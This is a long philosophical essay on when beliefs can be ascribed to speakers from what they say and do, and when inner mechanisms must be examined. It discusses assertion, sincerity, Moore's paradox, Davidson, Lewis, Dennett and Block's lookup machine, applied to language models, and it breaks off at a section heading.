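# Attributing beliefs from what a system says, and when its inner mechanism must be examined

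## What it means to say something, to believe it, and to look inside the speaker

Ascription means attributing a mental state, such as a belief, to someone or something. Most ascriptions of belief rest on speech. When a person says that something is so, listeners take that person to believe it, usually without thinking about the person's brain. Many people now treat computer programs that answer in fluent English much the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether this practice is sound, and about which speakers, if any, we should assess by examining the process that produces what they say. Part of the dispute belongs to the philosophy of language, which studies what a speaker does in saying something, and part to the philosophy of mind, which studies what it is to believe something.

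Suppose five speakers produce the sentence "The bridge is closed." An honest colleague says it after driving past the barriers that morning. A liar who crossed the bridge an hour ago says it to make his listener take the long road and arrive late. A double agent, who has worked for years inside one intelligence service while loyal to its rival, says it in a report to his superiors. A patient with severe memory loss, who has been in hospital for months, says it when a nurse asks why she did not go to work today. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, produces it when a driver asks about a route.

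Understanding the sentence is the easy part. A hearer who knows English and knows which bridge the speaker means knows what must be the case for the sentence to be true, and this is the same for all five speakers. Even the liar can deceive the hearer with the sentence only if the hearer understands it.

Ascribing a belief is a further step, and the five cases differ. The colleague believes that the bridge is closed. Once the listener knows that the liar is lying, it is clear that the liar believes the bridge is open. The double agent is harder to judge, because he has good reason to keep his superiors' trust by sending them accurate reports, and he may well believe this one. The patient does not want to deceive anyone. She may be confabulating, which means filling a gap in her memory with a false statement without noticing the gap, and ten minutes later she may give the nurse a different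 reason with equal assurance. It is unclear whether something she holds to so briefly is a belief. With the language model, philosophers disagree even about whether anyone has asserted anything.

### Assertion, sincerity and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. A speaker can utter the same words without making the claim. The German logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of an utterance from its assertoric force. For example, a speaker who says "If the bridge is closed, we will take the ferry" utters the words "the bridge is closed" but leaves open whether it is. An actor who says "The bridge is closed" on stage does not assert it either. So a hearer has to grasp both what the words mean and whether the speaker is putting them forward as true.

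Presenting something as true is not enough to make an assertion, because people who guess or conjecture do that too. Many philosophers therefore add that the speaker becomes answerable for the claim. C. S. Peirce held that an asserter becomes liable to social or moral penalties if the claim proves false and there is no good excuse. On John MacFarlane's later formulation, an asserter who is appropriately challenged must give adequate grounds for the claim or pass the challenge on to the person whose word he relied on, unless he withdraws the claim. Assertion, then, is saying something in a way that presents it as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. The colleague can answer "How do you know?" by mentioning the barriers. The liar has taken on the same liability, which is why his listener may blame him later.

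It is much less clear who is responsible for what a language model says. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne discuss the proposal that chatbots assert only by proxy, as a daughter may speak on behalf of her father, who makes the assertion and is responsible for it. On this proposal, persons or companies are responsible for artificial speech, or nobody is. Williams and Bayne object that it underplays the ways in which advanced chatbots seem to be more than conduits for other people's speech. Another argument denies that there is any assertion at all, because asserting involves intentionally deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes, and a system without real intentions cannot decide anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a reply. Even if the output is only "quasi-assertion", perhaps the attitudes behind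 an ordinary assertion make no difference to how a hearer gains knowledge from it, much as travellers learn about a delay from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer made the announcement. This reply does not settle whether the system believes anything. Its output might be a useful source of knowledge even if it has no beliefs, and belief does not require assertion either, since a dog may believe that dinner is coming without asserting anything.

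The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "belief" for, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. We can believe something without thinking about it. Even while asleep, the colleague still believes that the bridge is closed. Beliefs typically arise from looking and from inference, combine with desires to produce intentions, and lead to assertions when conditions favour candour. An assertion is therefore one of several effects of a belief, which matters a good deal when we doubt a speaker's word.

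Sincerity is the match between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes. *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran, 2005) argues, more precisely, that a sincere speaker says what he *takes himself* to believe. Suppose a man has a repressed belief that he is a coward and does not think he believes it. If he says he is a coward, he speaks insincerely, even though he has reported his actual belief. Conversely, someone who is honestly wrong about his own mind speaks sincerely while reporting a belief he does not have. The two standards usually agree because people are mostly right about what they believe, and Moran doubts that a practice of telling one another things could exist if they were not. The patient may therefore be entirely sincere, but her sincerity guarantees only that she says what she takes herself to believe.

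A speaker can also be insincere without deceiving anyone. Moran describes a student in an oral examination who explains the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, with slavery played down, though he is unconvinced by that account. The teacher wants to know whether he has understood the lectures, so he misleads nobody by asserting things he does not believe. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a similar example of a teacher, Stella, who is a firm creationist but recognises that the scientific evidence is against her, and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Many people find her assertion quite proper. A hearer who concluded that the student or Stella believed what they said would be wrong, though neither had lied.

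### Moore's paradox

A puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942 shows that assertion and belief are closely connected, even though these cases might suggest otherwise. It sounds absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet the sentence is not a contradiction, because it can be raining without the speaker believing it. The absurdity goes away if the person or tense changes, as in "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" or "It was raining, but I didn't believe it."

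Moore explained that a man who asserts something implies that he believes or knows it at that moment. By asserting the first half of the sentence, the speaker implies a belief that he denies having in the second half, so the clash comes from the act of asserting. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give an example in which someone says such a sentence without asserting its first half. A teacher asks each pupil to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This is not odd, because Robin has not vouched for the first part.

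The liar implies just as firmly as the colleague does that he believes the bridge is closed, or his lie would not work. Max Black and Donald Davidson accordingly held that an asserter *represents herself* as believing what she says. This kind of representing is difficult to define exactly. A person who says "There are black swans" makes a claim about swans and none about herself, and an actor represents himself as believing many things that he does not ask the audience to think he believes. On any reading, though, Moore's paradox connects assertion with the belief a speaker presents, which the speaker may or may not have.

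The absurdity also comes in degrees. In six experiments with 600 participants, Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, found that people judge Moorean sentences more acceptable than outright contradictions. Some may be reasonable. For example, an inspector who has tested a glass skywalk but still steps back from it, expecting the glass to give way, might describe her situation quite well by saying, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is."

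Language models sort such sentences much as people do. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models whether sentences built from 200 everyday propositions made sense, and overall the models ranked coherent sentences highest, then Moorean ones, then contradictions. When the scenario had Robin read the words aloud, the share of "yes" answers to the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 with it off, against 6 and 15 for a coherent sentence. The researchers then asked each model what a speaker would say in each of twelve situations and, separately, which of those situations a speaker of the Moorean sentence might be in. The two sets of answers should agree if the models reach their verdicts by thinking about speakers, but for most models they did not. With reasoning on, models said the speaker might be in 27 to 58 per cent of the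 situations that their own earlier answers had ruled out, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply a remembered rule. Some models name Moore in over 89 per cent of their written reasoning. This finding concerns how models judge Robin's assertions, and does not settle whether a model that produces "The bridge is closed" believes it.

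### Three questions about the inside of a speaker

People who ask whether a speaker's inner workings matter to belief may be asking any of three questions, and people arguing about language models in particular often shift from one to another.

*Does having a belief partly consist in an inner process?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief imagines Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who walks out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Everything he does or would do is normal by human standards. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. If nothing in his head resembles the stored representations that many philosophers think humans have, some hold that he still believes it, because believing something is just an overall readiness to act as though it is so. Others regard that readiness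 as good evidence of belief, but not as belief itself. Watching Rudolfo for longer will not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about everything he does and differ over what belief is.

*Would inner evidence improve our judgement?* A philosopher who thinks belief is only a pattern of conduct can say yes, because inner evidence can help predict conduct. Good brakes are brakes that stop the car, but a mechanic may still learn from the pads that a set of brakes will fail next month. A philosopher who thinks belief requires an inner process may doubt that anyone can yet read that process well enough to learn much more than ordinary conversation reveals.

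*When must we look inside?* Looking inside a system is necessary only when the other evidence leaves a doubt that matters and only looking inside can remove it. Evidence can be helpful without being necessary. A fingerprint would make you more confident that the man at the door is your brother, but you don't need one to recognize him.

These questions apply unequally to the five speakers. The liar raises only a question of evidence, because nobody doubts that he has beliefs. The language model raises all three questions. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that such systems cannot have beliefs, and treat the question as largely empirical. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan warns that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature. If he is right, fluent talk is weak evidence of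 belief in the cases where it impresses people most. His warning leaves open what better evidence would be, and that evidence need not come from inside the machine.

### The statement, wider conduct and the mechanism

Three kinds of evidence bear on what a speaker believes. The *statement* is a single assertion taken by itself. *Wider conduct* is everything the speaker says and does over time, along with what the speaker would do in other circumstances. The *mechanism* is the internal process, in a brain or a program, that produces what the speaker says.

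A speaker takes responsibility for a belief by stating it, which sets the statement apart from the other two. Moran borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman a distinction between the expression a person gives and the expression he gives off. A man's gratitude may be so plain in his face that saying thank you would tell no one anything new, but people still want him to say it, because he then owns up to the feeling and addresses it to someone. Similarly, a colleague who says that the bridge is closed offers her word as a reason to believe it and stands ready to explain or defend it. Someone who merely notices her taking the long road home has to work out alone what that means. When a liar says that the bridge is closed, he gives expression to that belief, but an over-elaborate story about the barriers may also give off contempt for his listener.

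A statement can mislead, but the speaker's wider conduct often shows what they believe, so we don't always need to examine the mechanism. If the liar tells a friend on the telephone that he will be across the river in five minutes, and then drives onto the bridge, his listener doesn't need a brain scan to tell what he believes. The nurse can ask the patient the same question after lunch, or see whether she plans tomorrow's journey around the closure. The driver can put the question to the language model in different words, or ask for a complete route and check whether it avoids the bridge. Zheng and colleagues also reached their conclusion about remembered rules by asking further questions and comparing the answers, without examining the inside of the networks. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* goes further and argues that the study of behaviour has to come first.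 It compares this to neuroscience, where researchers cannot understand the brain without understanding what it enables an animal to do.

Wider conduct is also hard to judge from, because nobody observes all of it. Take a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps the opinion to himself. His public behaviour may match a loyal citizen's in every detail. He differs in what he says silently to himself and what he would say aloud if the political climate changed, and an observer in 1937 sees neither. Similarly, the double agent has filed faithful reports for years. His superiors might still learn something without looking inside him, for instance by giving him a false document that nobody else has and seeing whether the rival service acts on it. Such a test creates a situation in which loyal and disloyal agents behave differently. The case for examining the mechanism is strongest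 when no one can devise such a test or wait for its result.

Three views dominate the dispute. Two concern what belief is, and the third concerns what a hearer is entitled to assume. The first, interpretationism, holds that words and conduct are enough for belief. A speaker believes something if and only if ascribing that belief explains and predicts the speaker well as a largely rational agent. The second view holds that no pattern of speech and action amounts to belief unless the right kind of inner state or process underlies it. Representationalism requires an internal representation that plays a certain role in thought and action, while what Ned Block calls psychologism, a related view about intelligence, requires the right kind of internal processing. The third view applies to a hearer who takes the personal stance, which means treating someone as a person to address, believe, blame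 and hold to their word. Such a hearer may accept that the person believes what they assert unless a defeater turns up, a specific piece of evidence that cancels or weakens that conclusion.

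## The view that words and conduct are enough

Interpretationists hold that a speaker's wider conduct and its surroundings together settle what she believes. On this view, once we grant that a belief explains what she does, it makes no sense to ask whether she *really* has it. Lederman and Mahowald note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that each belief need not have its own neuron, and that the believer need not be conscious.

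Critics object that conduct is only evidence of belief, just as a high thermometer reading is only evidence of an infection. Interpretationists reply that belief is unlike an infection in this respect. Their best argument begins with a speaker about whom the listener knows nothing.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what would allow us to understand someone whose language we do not know at all. Kurt says "Es regnet", and an interpreter proposes that he has said that it is raining. The interpreter cannot defend the proposal by citing what Kurt believes or intends, because he is still trying to find that out. He could work out what Kurt believes from the utterance if he knew what the words meant, or what the words mean if he knew what Kurt believes, but he starts out knowing neither.

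Davidson's interpreter therefore begins with the sentences that Kurt *holds true*. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, holding a sentence true is already an attitude to something meaningful, but Davidson thinks an interpreter can recognise this attitude before he knows what the sentence means. When two people argue in a foreign language, it can be obvious to an onlooker that one accepts a sentence and the other rejects it, even if nothing else about the quarrel is clear.

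An interpreter lodges with Sela, who speaks a language invented for this example, in a village with a bridge and a ferry. Every morning for a month, he repeats to her some sentences he has heard in the village and records whether she nods or shakes her head, and what is going on outside.

| Sentence | When Sela holds it true |
|---|---|
| Tama solu | Barriers stand across the bridge |
| Tama reku | Carts are crossing the bridge |
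| Nevo solu | The ferry lies chained to the quay |
| Nevo reku | The ferry is carrying passengers |

He assumes that Sela is mostly right about what goes on around her, so the circumstances in which she holds a sentence true are a fair guide to when it is true. He conjectures that "Tama solu" is true if and only if the bridge is closed. Then he looks for parts that recur. Perhaps "tama" stands for the bridge and "nevo" for the ferry, while "solu" applies to whatever is closed and "reku" to whatever is open. So far he has as many rules as sentences, four of each, but once he learns that "pashi" stands for the bakery, he can say when "Pashi solu" and "Pashi reku" would be true without having heard either. Davidson wanted a theory of this form for the whole language, in which a finite set of rules about words gives the conditions under which each sentence is true.

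On the twentieth morning Sela nods at "Tama solu", although workmen took the barriers away at dawn. The interpreter works out what the sentence means and what she believes together. The simpler explanation is that it means the bridge is closed, as he thought, and that Sela, who has not been out since supper, wrongly believes this. He could avoid attributing a mistake to her by taking "solu" to apply to anything that was closed the evening before, but that would spoil his account of the ferry and the bakery. An hour later she walks past the bridge, sees the carts and starts nodding at "Tama reku", as she should if he is right.

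He also assumes that Sela is largely rational. If his translation had her believing that the bridge was both open and closed, he would doubt the translation before he doubted her. Davidson calls these two assumptions the principle of charity, but the interpreter makes them out of necessity rather than kindness. If Sela were wrong about nearly everything around her, her nods would not match anything he could see, and he could not begin to translate. He can identify her mistake about the bridge only because so many of her other beliefs make sense.

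So far this is a method for finding out what someone believes. Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. There is a good argument for this in the case of meaning. Children learn a first language from what people around them say and do, so nobody could have taught or learned a meaning that made no difference to speech or conduct in any circumstances. The argument extends to belief if an interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. A critic can reply that an assumption the method needs may still be false of a particular speaker. For example, Sela may not be rational, even though her interpreter has to treat her as rational.

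### How the facts about Karl settle what he believes

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind or language. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what all his particles are doing, and what would happen if circumstances were different. From them, this person has to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our terms and in Karl's, and under what conditions his sentences are true. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind and language, not how anthropologists should go about discovering them. He assumes that the physical facts determine these other facts as far as anything does.

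Six principles constrain the answer, all drawn from common sense about people. Lewis's version of Charity requires Karl to believe roughly what we would have believed if we had lived his life, so it allows for errors like Sela's. More exactly, a single way of learning from experience must lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Generativity requires the rules of Karl's language to be finite and preferably simple, which is why Sela's interpreter looked for recurring words. Truthfulness ties meaning to a social practice. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, should believe there is one when he hears others shout it, and should take them to have similar attitudes. Manifestation requires that his beliefs normally show in what he would say, unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive.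 The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether they are expressed in his language or in ours.

Under the sixth principle, which Lewis calls Rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to make this precise with expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding the results. Of all the things Karl could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires.

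Suppose Karl has to cross Sela's river and cares only about time. The bridge route takes ten minutes if the bridge is open and sixty if it is closed, because he must then turn back for the ferry. Going straight to the ferry takes forty. If *p* is the probability he gives to the bridge's being closed, he can expect the bridge route to take 10(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 10 + 50*p* minutes, which exceeds forty only when *p* is above 0.6. So if Karl heads straight for the ferry, he must think it at least 60 per cent likely that the bridge is closed, and the interpreter can infer this from his choice of route without hearing him speak.

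But Karl may simply enjoy boats, in which case his choice shows much less. Davidson had this difficulty in mind when he compared the interpreter's problem, in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), with that of decision theorists, who have to infer both beliefs and desires from choices. A single choice fits many combinations of belief and desire, but a long series fits far fewer.

Lewis thinks that Davidson's procedure puts too much weight on the sentences a speaker holds true. He would start from all of the speaker's behaviour, treating speech as just one kind, and from the speaker's history of evidence. He would then work out the speaker's beliefs and desires before assigning meanings to his words. This order works well for liars, because an interpreter who already knows what a liar believes and wants can explain his false statement without taking it as a report of his belief.

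Two interpretations might satisfy the principles equally well. Lewis accepts this when no interpretation fits perfectly and different compromises are possible, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He does not accept that two *perfect* interpretations could disagree about what Karl believes, and says a proof that they could would only persuade him that we had overlooked a constraint. Interpretationists can accept the milder kind of indeterminacy. In the case of the patient with severe memory loss, there may be no further fact about her beliefs for a better interpreter to discover.

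Lewis only partly supports the view that conduct is enough. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that the belief he is after is "in the head", and that the right interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for his whole kind. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In every normal calculator of that model, a certain hardware state stores a certain number. The defective one can be in that state, and so store the number, even though the state does not play its usual part there. Likewise, Karl might believe he is a fool although nobody who studied him alone would say so. An interpreter could discover such a belief only by learning which state Karl is in and what that state does in other people. Lewis allows this only as an exception, since a state that failed to play its usual part in most people would no longer be that belief.

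### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett goes further than Lewis in separating belief from mechanism. His standard example, which Stich (2011) quotes at length in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, is a chess-playing computer. Someone who wants to predict its next move can take the *physical stance* and trace the currents through the machine by the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but no human could finish the calculation. They can take the *design stance* and work out from the program what the computer will do if nothing breaks. Or they can take the *intentional stance* and ask what a rational player with the computer's information would do to win. For a complicated program, the intentional stance is usually the only one that lets anyone predict the move in time.

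Dennett offers some rough rules for the intentional stance. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and how it can meet them. It does what would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires. Dennett calls any object we can usefully predict this way an intentional system, whatever its internal workings.

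Dennett illustrates the last point with two robots that copy a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, in different materials. Sally runs a different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from details such as delays and slips. A psychologist who wants to know how Mary thinks should study Ruth. But ascribing Mary's beliefs works equally well for predicting what each of the three will do, so on Dennett's view Sally has as good a claim to those beliefs as Ruth. Michael Dummett made a parallel claim about language in "What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976). He argued that if engineers built a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human being, even if its internal mechanism were entirely different.

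Dennett has a good reason for leaving the mechanism out. Suppose that believing that snow is white meant running a particular program. People differ so much in nature and upbringing that he sees no more reason to expect two of them to run the same program than to expect their brains to match chemically. If psychologists confirmed that people run different programs, we would have to conclude that they do not share the belief that snow is white, or perhaps that they have no beliefs at all. We would also lose our grounds for holding them responsible for anything, since only someone with beliefs and desires can act responsibly. It seems much more likely that a theory with this result is mistaken about belief. The argument does not apply to every view that requires examining the mechanism, because a critic may ask for something more general than a shared program, but it does show that ordinary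 ascriptions of belief never depended on a shared program.

In his early work Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions", useful for predicting what a system will do. That makes it hard to see how anyone could be right or wrong about them. In "True Believers" (1981) he defended a firmer position, that belief is objective but can be seen only from the intentional stance. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A man telephones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, by tracking an enormous number of particles. But if they never take the intentional stance they will miss something real, because the car would have arrived all the same if the husband had taken another road or used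 different words.

"Real Patterns" (1991) explains what the Martians miss. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. A picture of black and white stripes has a pattern because "ten stripes of equal width" can replace a long list of dots, and it still has the pattern if a few dots are wrong. Beliefs and desires likewise give a shorter description of conduct. That description is available whether or not anyone notices it, which is why belief is objective.

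Stich thinks much of Dennett's view is close to the truth, but he objects to Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality". People forget things and reason badly, and what it would be rational to do is then a poor guide to what they will do. He would drop the fictions and the ideal rationality and keep a less demanding notion of an intentional system. Interpretationists can accept much of this. Lewis had already asked the interpreter to allow for the errors that a person's evidence and training would produce. But interpretationists cannot give up rationality altogether, because no one could predict anything from a set of beliefs and desires that gave its owner no reason for anything.

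### Why typed words are too little

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Davidson, although an interpretationist, did not accept this as a test of thought. In "Turing's Test" (1990) he objected that the judge sees too little, because typed words alone do not show how the machine's sentences connect with the world.

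If the interpreter of Sela's language had only a printed record of two villagers' conversations, he might learn which sentences tend to follow which, but he could not tell that "tama" had anything to do with a bridge. A judge who reads English on a screen does not notice this gap because he supplies the connections between words and things himself. Davidson proposed letting the judge watch how the machine deals with its surroundings and find out how it came to use its words as it does. He did not ask to have the machine opened. If a program's reports of road closures change when workmen put up barriers, the judge already has a little of what Davidson wanted.

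Dennett took the same attitude to Cog, a humanoid robot that a group at MIT was building in the 1990s. Its designers meant it to go through a long infancy and learn about things by handling them. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) imagines Cog finding a thorn in its finger, recognising it as bad, and pulling it out for that reason. He thinks it would be hard to persuade the engineers that Cog still lacked some special quality that we have when we remove thorns, unless lacking it would make Cog blunder somewhere. A critic who thinks that belief requires a certain kind of inner process will find this unfair, because it counts only practical failures as evidence that something is missing.

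### Starting from "it answered my question"

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all begin with a theory of what an interpreter does. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach a similar conclusion about language models without starting from such a theory. They start from an ordinary user's report that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France and answered it. They then rely on connections between mental states that we take for granted with people. Answering a question knowingly requires understanding it, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France requires believing it. Answering is also something one does on purpose, so it involves goals and intentions. From these connections they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They insist that this argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain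 causal role, and it doesn't need interpretationism either. On their view, we can recognise an answer without a theory of what makes something an answer, just as we can recognise a dog without a theory of what makes something a dog.

The argument then depends on the first observation. Sceptics will say that ChatGPT answers questions only in the loose sense that a web page of frequently asked questions does, without understanding anything. Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that such reports are loose talk or pretence, and ChatGPT obviously differs from the web page in that it can deal with a follow-up question about Paris. But anyone who appeals to this difference is relying on a pattern of conduct as well as the one answer, and such a pattern is what Dennett would have asked for in the first place. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly ask whether a language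 model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find some encouraging evidence in how models play games, but think the data inconclusive.

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing in answering a popular opposing argument. Many critics describe how a language model works and conclude that it is "just" a device for continuing text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, called such models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever point out that critics need a separate argument for the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

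A more careful sceptic may add that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system understands them, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he set out to prove. This reply seems too quick. The sceptic could describe the outputs neutrally, as strings of words, and argue that ascribing understanding to the system does not help explain or predict them. That would not beg the question, but it would take a great deal of work, and Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody has done it. It would also commit the sceptic to Dennett's standard, under which whether the system understands depends on what ascribing understanding adds to our predictions.

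They also argue that a system's blunders don't show that it has no mind. Small children invent facts, give irrelevant answers and walk off mid-conversation, yet we never doubt that they have beliefs. Aliens with perfect memories would be foolish to decide that humans have no minds because they cannot recall what happened 742 days ago. Still, the kind of mistake matters to an interpreter. Sela's error about the bridge was easy to understand given what she had seen. If she had nodded and shaken her head at random, he could not have ascribed any belief to her.

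### Does the view find beliefs everywhere?

We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating in a cold room by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, so interpretationists seem to have to grant that thermostats have beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita extends the objection to more modern machines. He says that a robot vacuum cleaner does not want to search the flat for dust, however well that story fits its movements, and that the chess computer Deep Blue may be crunching data about positions without pondering any moves. He thinks interpretationists make the same mistake about language models. Words like "believe" and "know" suggest the psychology of living creatures, but the models have a very different architecture.

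Dennett answers that an ascription has to let us predict something that we could not have predicted just as easily without it. In "True Believers" he notes that we could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would not move. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostat hardly helps more, because anyone who knows that it contains a switch that closes in the cold can predict everything it will do. By contrast, Deep Blue's programmers could not work through the program by hand to find its next move, but a strong player who asks what move would be best has a reasonable chance of guessing it.

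The range of behaviour that a belief predicts also matters. If Sela believes that the bridge is closed, we can expect her to nod at "Tama solu", set out for the ferry, warn a neighbour who has a cart to take across, and look surprised when she sees traffic on the bridge. These acts have almost nothing physical in common, but they all make sense for someone who thinks the bridge is closed. The thermostat's supposed belief affects only the heating. Deep Blue falls in between, since the beliefs we ascribe to it predict a great variety of moves but nothing outside chess. Dennett draws no sharp line along this scale and sees no need for one.

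Interpretationists disagree about how simple a creature or machine can be and still have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald allow that very simple creatures may have them. Davidson was far stricter. The philosopher Diana Couto reports that he held that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another. This rules out thermostats but also dogs, which is a serious drawback, since most people who have kept a dog would rather attribute beliefs to a few borderline machines than deny that dogs think.

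Lederman and Mahowald describe a case in which attributing beliefs and intentions to a language model would help explain its behaviour. A model can make up a name for a newly created object. Someone who regards models as copying devices, like a printing press, can say that most of their words inherit a meaning from the texts that people wrote. The new name cannot have inherited its reference this way, because nobody in those texts used it for that object. The behaviour is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions. However, it is one kind of behaviour, and an interpreter would want to know whether the same beliefs and intentions also explained what the model did elsewhere.

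DeVita would not accept these replies, because he thinks "belief" refers to a kind of state found in creatures with brains. Interpretationists dispute exactly this, so he cannot use it as a premise against them. His worry about the word is more reasonable, since readers told that a model "believes" something may imagine much more than a pattern of conduct. David Chalmers proposes the term *quasi-beliefs*, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and prefers diagrams of how information flows from a query through a store of data to an output. His counterpart of knowledge is a query that draws an answer from the store, and his counterpart of belief adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. But the diagram for knowledge fits a library catalogue as well as a language model,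 so it is at least as permissive as the view he rejects.

Requiring rich conduct rules out thermostats as believers because their conduct is so limited. But Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply by looking it up in an enormous stored list, and if such a machine's conduct were as rich as Sela's, the requirement would not rule it out.

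## The view that the right inner process is required

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes his machine to defend psychologism. If psychologism is true, two systems could respond alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not at all, because different processes produce their responses. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, so the word covers dull people as well as clever ones. He argues against the idea that intelligence consists in what a system can do, and he begins by stating that idea as well as he can.

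### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest behavioral definition of intelligence uses Turing's test and counts a system as intelligent if and only if the judge cannot tell it from a person. Intelligence then depends on who the judge is. An expert might fail an intelligent machine because of its odd style, and a naive judge might pass almost anything. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist mainly by looking for key words. Anyone who mentions their father gets a stock question about fathers. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block reports in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest in Boston took a version of ELIZA for a person.

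Block therefore drops the judge and considers the proposal that intelligence is a *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a *sensible* reply without mentioning thought. He speaks of a capacity rather than a disposition because what people are disposed to do depends on what else they believe and want, and on whether their bodies work. A paralysed woman and a prisoner who has decided to play dumb may both think perfectly well without replying. Both have the capacity, because the woman would reply sensibly if her muscles recovered and the prisoner would if he wanted to.

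On the improved account, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This account is hard to fault because, although people can pretend to be in pain, it is difficult to see how something without thoughts could pretend perfectly to have them, whatever anyone asked it. Block tries to describe a machine that could do this.

### A list of every sensible conversation

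The number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a person can type only so much in an hour. Block imagines a very large team that goes through them all and stores in a machine those in which one party's remarks make sense. To give the replies a consistent character, the team might ask what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types something, the machine searches for the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge replies, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth.

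If the judge asks the way to the station, the machine might type "The bridge is closed, so take the ferry." If he asks how it knows, it finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line, "I saw the barriers this morning." It can also withdraw the claim under pressure or complain that he keeps asking. It says everything one would expect from a speaker who believes that the bridge is closed, and it would have done as well on any other topic. If having a belief is just behaving in ways that attributing the belief explains and predicts well, the machine seems to believe that the bridge is closed.

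Block thinks that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. But if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, Block thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it.

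The machine only types, but Block extends the example to a robot. He imagines Martians with eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would deny them intelligence because of their eyes. Yet only a finite number of these picture sequences can occur in an hour, so a team could in principle list a suitable movement for each. The extension matters because Davidson wanted the judge to see how a machine deals with its surroundings. The robot would walk up to the barriers, turn round and set off for the ferry.

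### How large the list would have to be

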